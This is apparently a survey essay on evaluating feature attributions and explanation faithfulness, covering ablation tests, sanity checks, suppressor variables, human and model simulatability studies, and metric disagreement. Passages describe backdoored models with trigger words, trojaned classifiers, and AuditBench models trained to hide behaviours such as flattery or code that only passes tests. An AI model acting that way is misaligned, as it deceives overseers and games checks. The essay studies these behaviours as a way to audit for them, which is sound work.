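Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. Either was enough, just as either a steady income or a guarantor was enough for the lender. An explanation that highlighted the dog would therefore have scored lower on the benchmark even though it wasn't wrong. The benchmark's ideal map was also flawed because a background with the dog cut out still contains the dog's outline, so a network that used the outline could produce the same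 map.

Even when researchers make a dataset from scratch, they can't tell from the data alone which features a trained network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, sensibly advises them to report a model's accuracy before assuming that it learned the intended reasoning, but that check would not have revealed the problem with this network.

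### Networks built by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting every weight themselves. Their main network looks at coloured patches on a plain background and identifies the colour that covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small standard image classifier. To detect a colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B, it computes

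C(r, g, b) = max( 0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 )

where each I is 1 if that value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. C is 1 only when all three match, so each detector is an AND gate. Later layers count the matching pixels. Pixels of the colour in question count for it, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues could test the choice of baseline directly because the network's neutral colour is known. Integrated Gradients passed their test when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey with all three colour values at 20, but failed when the baseline was black. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.

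They then ranked attribution methods in two ways, by agreement with the known answer and by ablation scores. They also built a second version of the network that behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks can. It has extra channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the counting layers at random. These are the rank correlations between each ablation score and the known answer:

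| Ablation score | Ordinary version | Erratic version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes many random sets of N features and checks whether the change in output correlates with the sum of their scores. It did best on both versions, which fits the complaint that insertion and deletion check too few subsets. The fall from 0.42 to 0.02 is unusually direct evidence for the out-of-distribution objection, because the correct explanation was the same for both versions and only the response to unfamiliar colours differed.

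Some of the disagreement on the ordinary version may come from the comparison itself. Insertion uses only the order of the pixels, while the agreement score, F₁, also depends on the sizes of their scores. Suppose a map gives half of the target-coloured pixels a score of 1, the other half 0.1, and every other pixel zero or less. All the credit is in the right place, so precision is 1, but the average score of the relevant pixels is 0.55, which counts as the recall. F₁ is then

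2 · 1 · 0.55 / (1 + 0.55) = 0.71

The map loses almost a third of the marks although it puts every target-coloured pixel ahead of the rest.

### Unit tests for interactions

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, apply the idea to small networks that each have one kind of behaviour, like unit tests in software. Running an explanation method on a model whose reasoning is already known is called a white-box check. The simplest network computes a weighted sum, and the additive methods did well on it, as they should. Six of the seven methods had an average squared error of 0.000, and the seventh, a variant of LIME that shrinks small scores, had 0.005.

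The interaction test uses features in pairs. A category, such as "young" or "old", sets the weight of a number, such as salary. Lee and colleagues ran the test on hand-built networks and on ordinary networks trained for the same task. The table gives the average squared error for five of the methods:

| Method | Hand-built | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 |
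| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Integrated Gradients was perfect on the hand-built networks but no better than sampled Shapley values on the trained ones, where the results also varied a lot between runs. In another test, where some features cancel others, Integrated Gradients did worse on the hand-built networks, with an error of 0.175, than on the trained ones, with an error of 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer gradients drop to zero. A method's results on a hand-built network are therefore a poor guide to its results on a trained network, even one that performs the same task.

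It is also unclear what the correct scores are when features interact. Lee and colleagues derived theirs by ablating inputs to a baseline, usually zero, so their test still depends on the choices made in ablation. For the product ab, the leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1, while the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5. A benchmark that treated either set as correct would mark the other wrong.

Some errors in the results come from calculation. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, but their errors on a network that computes an AND were 0.355 and 0.010 respectively, so at least one of them must have given a poor estimate.

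Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the more reliable of two versions, leave-one-out scoring, which removes one word at a time, gave the trigger all the credit. Shapley sampling gave it 67% and Integrated Gradients 4%. This is an ideal case for leave-one-out scoring, because one word decides the response and no other word can substitute for it.

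The tests also have a more modest use in finding software errors, which doesn't depend on any of these disputes. Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a popular software library, handled a step of the DeepLIFT method differently from the original paper. Correcting that step lowered the error on one test from 62.9 to 0.

### Randomising the model

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using any model, and the result can look like a good explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks to catch attribution methods whose maps also don't depend on the model. One replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, usually starting at the output and working back, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and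 compares its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't reveal what the model has learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps showed no change however many layers were randomised. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the maps stayed similar when the comparison ignored the signs of the scores. When it included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remains partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input (or its distance from a baseline), and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

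A method can pass the randomisation check and still give a wrong explanation. Suppose a method works out the correct scores for the lender's model and then swaps the scores for income and savings. It passes because its scores change whenever the weights change, but its explanation is wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one of the two checks. They also advise against supporting strong claims about a model's reasoning only with a method that is largely insensitive to the weights.

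### When a good method fails and noise passes

A method can also fail the randomisation check while working properly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example using handwritten digits. Its authors scattered noise over each image and used the noise's intensity to encode the digit. Expected Gradients then produced matching maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and for an untrained one. A scattered map is reasonable for the trained network because the useful evidence is scattered, but the untrained network produces a scattered map anyway. The authors designed the images to get this result, but they point out that nobody knows what a correct map looks like for natural photographs.

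Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ordinary data can make the maps for a trained and a random network look alike. If a picture contains only a digit, both maps may highlight it. They therefore added a shape to some of the pictures and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and its map for a random network looked different from both.

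This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The earlier finding that its maps hardly changed on ordinary photographs still stands and is a good reason not to use those maps for debugging. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on judging example maps by eye, though they knew in advance which object mattered.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise can pass. One common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, is calculated patch by patch as

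SSIM = [ (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] · [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If a method ignores the model and draws new random numbers each time, the covariance is about zero, so the second factor is close to zero when C₂ is small. The method therefore gets an excellent score on a check meant to catch methods that ignore the model. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on this check.

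Binder and colleagues also object to randomising layers from the output backwards, because the lower layers keep their learned weights. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful explanation must give the lake's surface a score of zero before and after randomisation. A noisier explanation would change more and so do better on the check. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising one layer can also leave the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should stay similar too.

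Binder and colleagues became interested in these problems because the randomisation check and ablation gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat several gradient methods when the team blurred parts of the image, but did worse when the team randomised the weights. This conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong, since blurring has the same problems as any other baseline. Several members of the team also helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation. But their argument about noise is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the ablation results.

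Recent papers still use the randomisation check, but the result can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but the top tenth of each map overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is high for any two fairly even maps with positive scores. For example, (5, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 5) have a similarity of 0.99 but different top features.

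*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for one of its methods after randomising the last three layers, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues. If a researcher reports only one of these measures, that choice may determine whether a method appears to pass the check.

### Features that help without being related to the target

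Known-answer tests require someone to define a correct explanation. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that researchers rarely do this. They propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, under which a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target (what the model predicts). A doctor who sees an explanation highlight a patient's age will probably assume that age is related to the disease.

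Suppressor variables break this requirement. They improve a prediction although they are unrelated to the target, usually because they help to remove noise from another feature. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A model could estimate how far a patient's pressure is above normal:

f = pressure − (90 + 0.5 · age)

For a 70-year-old with a pressure of 150, the output is 25. Replacing the age with an average of 50 raises it to 35, so age gets a score of −10. This score describes the formula correctly, and the Shapley value is the same because the model is additive. But a reader might wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease.

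Suppressors can get large scores. In one of the examples that Haufe and colleagues use, the first feature contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains only noise that is correlated with the first feature's. The best linear model gives them weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in their illustration, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. The feature that is unrelated to the target gets slightly more weight than the one that contains the signal.

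SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all give importance to suppressors in such examples. Removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that highlights it looks faithful in an ablation test. The 12 noise features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset had the same effect on the original linear model.

A defender of these methods can reply that the model does use the patient's age, so a faithful explanation has to report it. This is again the choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but argue that this isn't enough for the purposes people have in mind. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing an effect of sex from another measurement. An auditor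 needs to know which, but the explanation's score is compatible with both. This is a good argument against reading too much into the score, even when it accurately reports what the model uses.

Their preferred alternative for linear models, called Pattern, relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the blood-pressure example, age would get zero because the output doesn't vary with age across patients. But like observational Shapley values, Pattern can credit a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

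The statistical association property also causes problems when features interact. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population has each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant is related to the disease by itself, because half the people with it and half the people without it are ill. A method that satisfies the property must therefore score both variants at zero, although together they determine who is ill. Yet Haufe and colleagues mention discovering interacting genes as one purpose of explanations. Scoring the two variants as a pair would solve the problem.

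Nobody knows how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

Suppressors may affect the answers in Zhou and colleagues' planted tests. One of their artefacts darkens the centre of a photograph, and a network could detect this by comparing the centre with the surrounding pixels. Those pixels are unrelated to the random labels, so they can't produce high accuracy alone, but they can help. Some of the credit that SHAP gave to pixels outside the artefact's area may therefore have described the network correctly, though it would still be an error under the statistical association property.

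Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it, by training models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and checking that the method highlights them. If developers use their own data and type of network, these test models would be much closer to the real model than a hand-built network is. A failure would be a strong reason to choose another method, but a success would be weaker evidence because the real model may rely on an artefact that nobody thought to include in the test.

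## Should explanations be judged by what they help someone predict or find?

Many researchers judge an explanation by whether it makes someone better at a task, because even a correct attribution is of little use to a person who can't do anything with it. A compliance officer checking the lender's model, for example, may need to predict whether it will refuse the next applicant, notice when it has made a mistake, or discover that it relies on something it shouldn't.

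In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, researchers observe people doing the real job, such as loan officers reviewing applications. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, such as guessing the model's output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as an ablation score or a randomisation check. They argued that an evaluation should match what a paper claims, so a method advertised as helping loan officers should be tested with loan officers.

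### Predicting the model's output

A model is simulatable if a person can predict what it will do on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations improve such predictions. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. They used two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000.

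In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on other inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. Half of the model's outputs in this test were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answers. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

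The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns group the responses by data and the last two group the same responses by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that fixes the output) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
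| Prototype (a similar known example) | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant (LIME on the income data and prototypes in the counterfactual test), and chance alone would produce about one. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of it. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 13 points, so a study this small could have missed a moderate benefit.

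Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but produced no clear gain in accuracy. On film reviews, a one-point higher rating, from 4 to 5, was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the study didn't show that people make better use of explanations they rate more highly.

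Other early results were similar. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one study in which none of five explanations clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output, and another in which heatmaps didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures. A third study found a benefit, but its participants predicted outputs from explanations alone. Its result shows that the explanations contained information about the output, but not that they would help someone who could also see the input.

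### A placebo explanation

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, compared explanations with a placebo made of random importance scores, a control that most studies lack. They showed 796 online participants explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test used New York listings, so the first model was better. Each participant made ten such choices with one kind of explanation, which for some was the placebo.

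These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features, some often empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

People who saw random scores, a placebo with no information, were still right 60.2% of the time on the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing shown. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten examples with the smaller feature set and six of the ten with the larger one, which matches the placebo results almost exactly. Without the placebo, SHAP's 69.5% would look like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing, but about half of that gain came from other information on the screen.

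Ridge regression did 13.5 points worse than the placebo on the larger set, so an explanation can evidently draw people away from a crude cue that happens to work. Usefulness also depended heavily on the setting. With eight extra columns, SHAP went from one of several near-equal methods to clearly the best, and ridge regression went from the best to the worst.

### Looking for a flaw without knowing what it is

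In practice, the person checking a model often doesn't know what could be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore warned only one of two groups that a model might rely on an artefact in its training images. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A useful explanation should lower the rating of a defective model but not of a sound one. The medians were:

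| Explanation | Not warned: sound | Not warned: defective | Warned: sound | Warned: defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (sensitivity to a named concept) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who hadn't been warned. In their table, however, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered these people's median rating for defective models from 4 to 3 while leaving sound models at 4, so they raised some doubt. But a 3 is neutral, and it wouldn't keep a defective model out of a hospital. The median fell below the midpoint only for people who had been warned and used TCAV.

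In a separate analysis of X-rays, attribution maps often highlighted a hospital tag when the image contained one, even for models that ignored it. When the image had no tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the model had learned to rely on one. Even a faithful map can't mark a tag that isn't there, so part of the failure comes from which images people see. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) proposes a measure for the same situation and argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may reveal unknown artefacts. But a measurable difference between the explanations of sound and defective models is only a start, because a user normally has one model and nothing to compare it with.

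### When a language model explains itself

A language model can justify its answers in words, and another model can take the participant's place in a simulation test. This makes the test cheap enough to run thousands of times. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and record its answer and explanation.
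2. Choose a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Have a second model, the predictor, guess how the first will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Ask the first model about the new case and check both guesses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

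If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, or 4 to 11 percentage points before normalising. The predictors were less accurate when they read explanations by a different model that had given the same answer, even if that model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, not just sensible remarks about heart disease.

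In 5–15% of cases, though, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, chose not to swerve a car when staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. Its stated principle was to avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

Mayne and colleagues treat their score as a measure of faithfulness because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related cases. But an unfaithful explanation can also help. In the earlier example, the lender's model uses only income, and income and savings agree for 90% of applicants. An explanation that wrongly credits savings would let an observer predict the model's decision correctly for 90% of other applicants, compared with 50% by guessing, for a normalised gain of 0.8. If income and savings varied independently in the new cases, the gain would be 0.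 Mayne and colleagues use real cases to avoid unnatural inputs, but this leaves correlated features correlated, as in-painting does.

Explanations may help people less than they help the predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised the volunteers' confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct answers in 700 and could easily be chance. Participants sometimes dropped a correct guess because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

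When language models made the predictions, the average gains were about 15 points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the judges could apparently leave questions unanswered while people had to answer. Even on the questions that both answered, the judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Six years after Hase and Bansal, studies with people still show small and uncertain gains, and a model is a poor substitute for human participants.

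Models used as predictors can also skip the explanation and solve the task themselves, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They tested predictors on inputs chosen so that the original model had classified exactly half correctly, which means a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. A predictor that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To do that, it must have reproduced at least 40% of the original model's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.7), because the two tend to get the same inputs wrong. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

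An earlier remedy was to replace class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor needs the explanation. Poché and colleagues showed that this can fail. They used an explanation that only gives the real class behind each label, and it scored higher than every genuine method despite containing no information about how the model works. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy the predictor reaches without explanations, so their measure is less affected by predictors that succeed without them. But when that accuracy is already high, explanations can add little to it, which makes good ones hard to tell from bad ones.

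### Describing a neuron in words

An explanation of a single neuron in a network can also be judged by how well it helps predict the neuron's activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI introduced in 2023. GPT-4 reads five passages on which the neuron was most active and writes a description, such as "words about money". Given only that description, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activity on each word of new passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the same correlation and calls it faithfulness.

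A description can score well even if it is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" only in its financial sense, but the description is "the word bank". The test text has eight words. The neuron's activity is 10 on two financial uses of "bank" and 0 on two riverbanks and four other words. The description predicts 10 for all four uses of "bank" and 0 for the other words, so the correlation is 0.58. Without the riverbanks, it would be 1. The score therefore depends on whether the test includes near misses like these. *DECODE* (2026) points out that the examples users normally see, which all activate the neuron, can't show whether a description is specific. It compares descriptions from three language models on three scores each, so that disagreement can serve as a warning.

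Correlation also ignores scale, so predicting half the true activity everywhere doesn't lower the score. Knowing when a neuron is active doesn't reveal what it does to the output. OpenAI acknowledged this and compared its scores with a more compute-intensive test that ablates the neuron by replacing its real activity with the predicted activity. It also found that scores fell for larger models and that many neurons responded to several unrelated things.

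Recent work casts doubt on the scoring itself. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices about how to run the pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in the structure of the test data that let a scorer do well without using the description. For instance, if genuine examples and decoys differ in layout, a scorer can use that difference to tell them apart. A quick check would be to shuffle the descriptions between neurons and run the scorer again. Scores that stayed high would suggest that the scorer wasn't relying on the descriptions.

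### Blind audits

A harder test is an audit, in which someone plants a flaw in a model and auditors have to find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier, each of which made it mislabel images with a particular trigger. For example, it might label a picture containing a fork as a cicada. They then used nine tools to generate or select images likely to set off the wrong label, and showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. People shown the results of any single tool chose correctly no more than 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Nobody reliably identified triggers that consisted of a visual style, such as wood grain. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, and most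 were little or no better than an edge detector at highlighting it.

The same network contained four more trojans with secret triggers. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), five entrants tried to identify these triggers, using any method they chose. Two found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and one found only the spoon. The triggers worked on just 18–40% of images, so finding them was a success. But the entrants knew which wrong label each trigger produced, and both winning methods compared the network with a clean one. The participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had neither advantage. The competition also had no group working without interpretability tools, so it can't show how much the tools added to the entrants' skill.

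Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for language models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can chat with the target model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses at the behaviour.

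With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the target's internals helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the targets that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on targets with stronger training in secrecy.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One target model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into thousands of more specific components, identified components for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Other tools led the agent to investigate flaws the model didn't have. An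 audit score therefore reflects both the tool and its user, and a more capable agent might reverse the tools' ranking.

Tools that describe a network's activity in words are improving. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. This tool beat every other interpretability method on three tests of uncovering secrets, and on two it equalled or beat the best methods that only chat with the model. In *AuditBench*, it was among the best tools that look inside the model, but well behind the best prompting tools. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, judge a similar tool on several auditing tasks, including whether it reveals that a hint misled the model. All the scores rose early in training, but some later fell, so a tool tuned for one of these tasks can get worse at another.

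### Can an explanation be useful without being faithful?

An explanation can help someone find something even if it doesn't show what the model used, and sometimes that does no harm. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting 200 product images for defects did better when the AI explained its output than when it didn't, and took no longer. If an explanation draws an inspector's eye to a scratch, the inspector can see the scratch, so it doesn't matter whether the model used it.

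Most users can't check the reason so directly, so a false explanation can persuade them. Hong and Roth found that confidence rose with hardly any rise in accuracy, as one would expect if the explanations were more plausible than informative. This is a strong objection to ratings and surveys of trust, but a weaker one to tests that count correct predictions, because a persuasive falsehood will usually lead to wrong predictions. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) uses a test of this kind, in which people judge whether the AI's decision was right.

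A test of usefulness also can't show by itself which part of an explanation helped. Comparisons with a placebo, a baseline that only names the class, and an explanation from another model each rule out one uninteresting reason why it helped. Researchers could also delete one sentence of the explanation at a time. But if two sentences give the same reason, deleting either one alone could have little effect, even if that reason helped. Redundant features cause the same problem in ablation tests.

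Defenders of usefulness reply that faithfulness alone is worth little. An interaction formula with 200 terms may predict every ablation and still not help a loan officer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, accept this but add that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and ask for explanations that are both faithful and usable. They depart from this requirement when they propose that doctors treat a model's explanation as an argument to weigh, regardless of how the model reached its answer. An explanation used that way needs only to be medically sound.

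Their warning does apply to the lender's customers. An applicant who is told that her short credit history caused the refusal may spend two years building a longer one. If her income was the real cause, the lender will refuse her again.

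## Why do measures of faithfulness disagree, and how should one choose?

A lender could test its explanations for faithfulness before sending them to applicants, but it would have to choose a measure. Several studies have found that common measures rank the same explanations differently, so the choice can determine which explanation passes. The lender therefore needs a reason for choosing one measure over another.

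### How far the measures disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied three measures to one image classifier. They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model, on 10,000 small photographs. Two of the measures were versions of AOPC, one removing the highest-ranked pixels first and the other the lowest-ranked. The third replaced one pixel at a time and correlated the changes in output with the pixels' scores.

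The two removal orders gave opposite rankings. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the edge detector was one of the two best methods and gradient times input came last.

Part of the cause is that the output probability cannot exceed 100%. Gradient times input and SHAP rank evidence against the class lowest, and removing that evidence should raise the output. But the classifier was already over 99% confident about 59% of the images, so their output could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of 80% or less, both methods beat a random order. Logits have no such limit, so using them might have produced a different ranking.

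Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked the methods consistently from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliability. But a low alpha doesn't prove that a measure is faulty. If one method is more faithful on half the images and another on the other half, a perfect measure would also have an alpha near 0.

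The one-pixel correlation is still in use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses five measures, including one of the same kind. Leave-one-out scores get a perfect result on it by construction if they use the same baseline as the test.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, extended the comparison to 14 measures and eight datasets. They also concluded that the measures capture different properties, and found that results on one dataset often didn't hold on another, even for the randomisation check. Some of the disagreement between measures is unsurprising, because six examine only the top of a ranking and three only the bottom. Another tests whether an explanation stays stable under small changes to the input, which is a different property from faithfulness.

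In a study of five tabular datasets, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three measures:

- An ablation score, based on the model's performance as features are removed in ranked order.
- The prediction gap, which adds noise to the top k features and averages the size of the change in output.
- The bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of each method's set of explanations with the others and gives the best score to the method most like the rest.

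Barr and colleagues found "little consensus" among the three measures, but the ablation score and the prediction gap gave the same top three explanations, in the same order, on all five datasets. Those two disagreed only lower in the rankings. Only the bottleneck distance chose differently at the top. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, it has no built-in notion of faithfulness, and it will probably select a bad explanation if most of them are bad.

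They also tested the measures on a case with a known answer. They took the correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between inputs, so that each set was less faithful than the last. Only the ablation score got steadily worse, as it should have.

The same problem affects explanations that language models write in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail measures of faithfulness to explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Across four models, the measures disagreed on an average of 48.3% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two fair coins. A difference in leniency can't fully explain this, because although the more lenient measure passed an average of 104 explanations that the stricter one failed, the stricter one passed an average of 46 that the more lenient one failed.

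### Errors, different quantities or rival ideas?

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why measures might disagree. The measures may estimate the same quantity with different errors, in which case better measurement would make them agree. Each may correctly measure a different quantity. Or their designers may have conflicting ideas of faithfulness, and so disagree about which facts about a model matter.

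There is good evidence of measurement error. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) added noise to the input or the network's weights, too weak to change the prediction, and checked whether each measure still ranked the attribution methods the same way. They compared a version of the deletion test with Faithfulness Correlation, which tests random sets of features as Sensitivity-N does.

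On ImageNet photographs, with three methods to rank, Faithfulness Correlation gave a method the same rank 33–34% of the time, no better than the one-third expected from random ranking. The deletion test did so 71–72% of the time. The noise may have altered the explanations themselves, but this can't easily account for the gap, because both measures scored the same kinds of explanation. On handwritten digits, with six methods and a chance level of 17%, even the deletion test gave a method the same rank only about 30% of the time.

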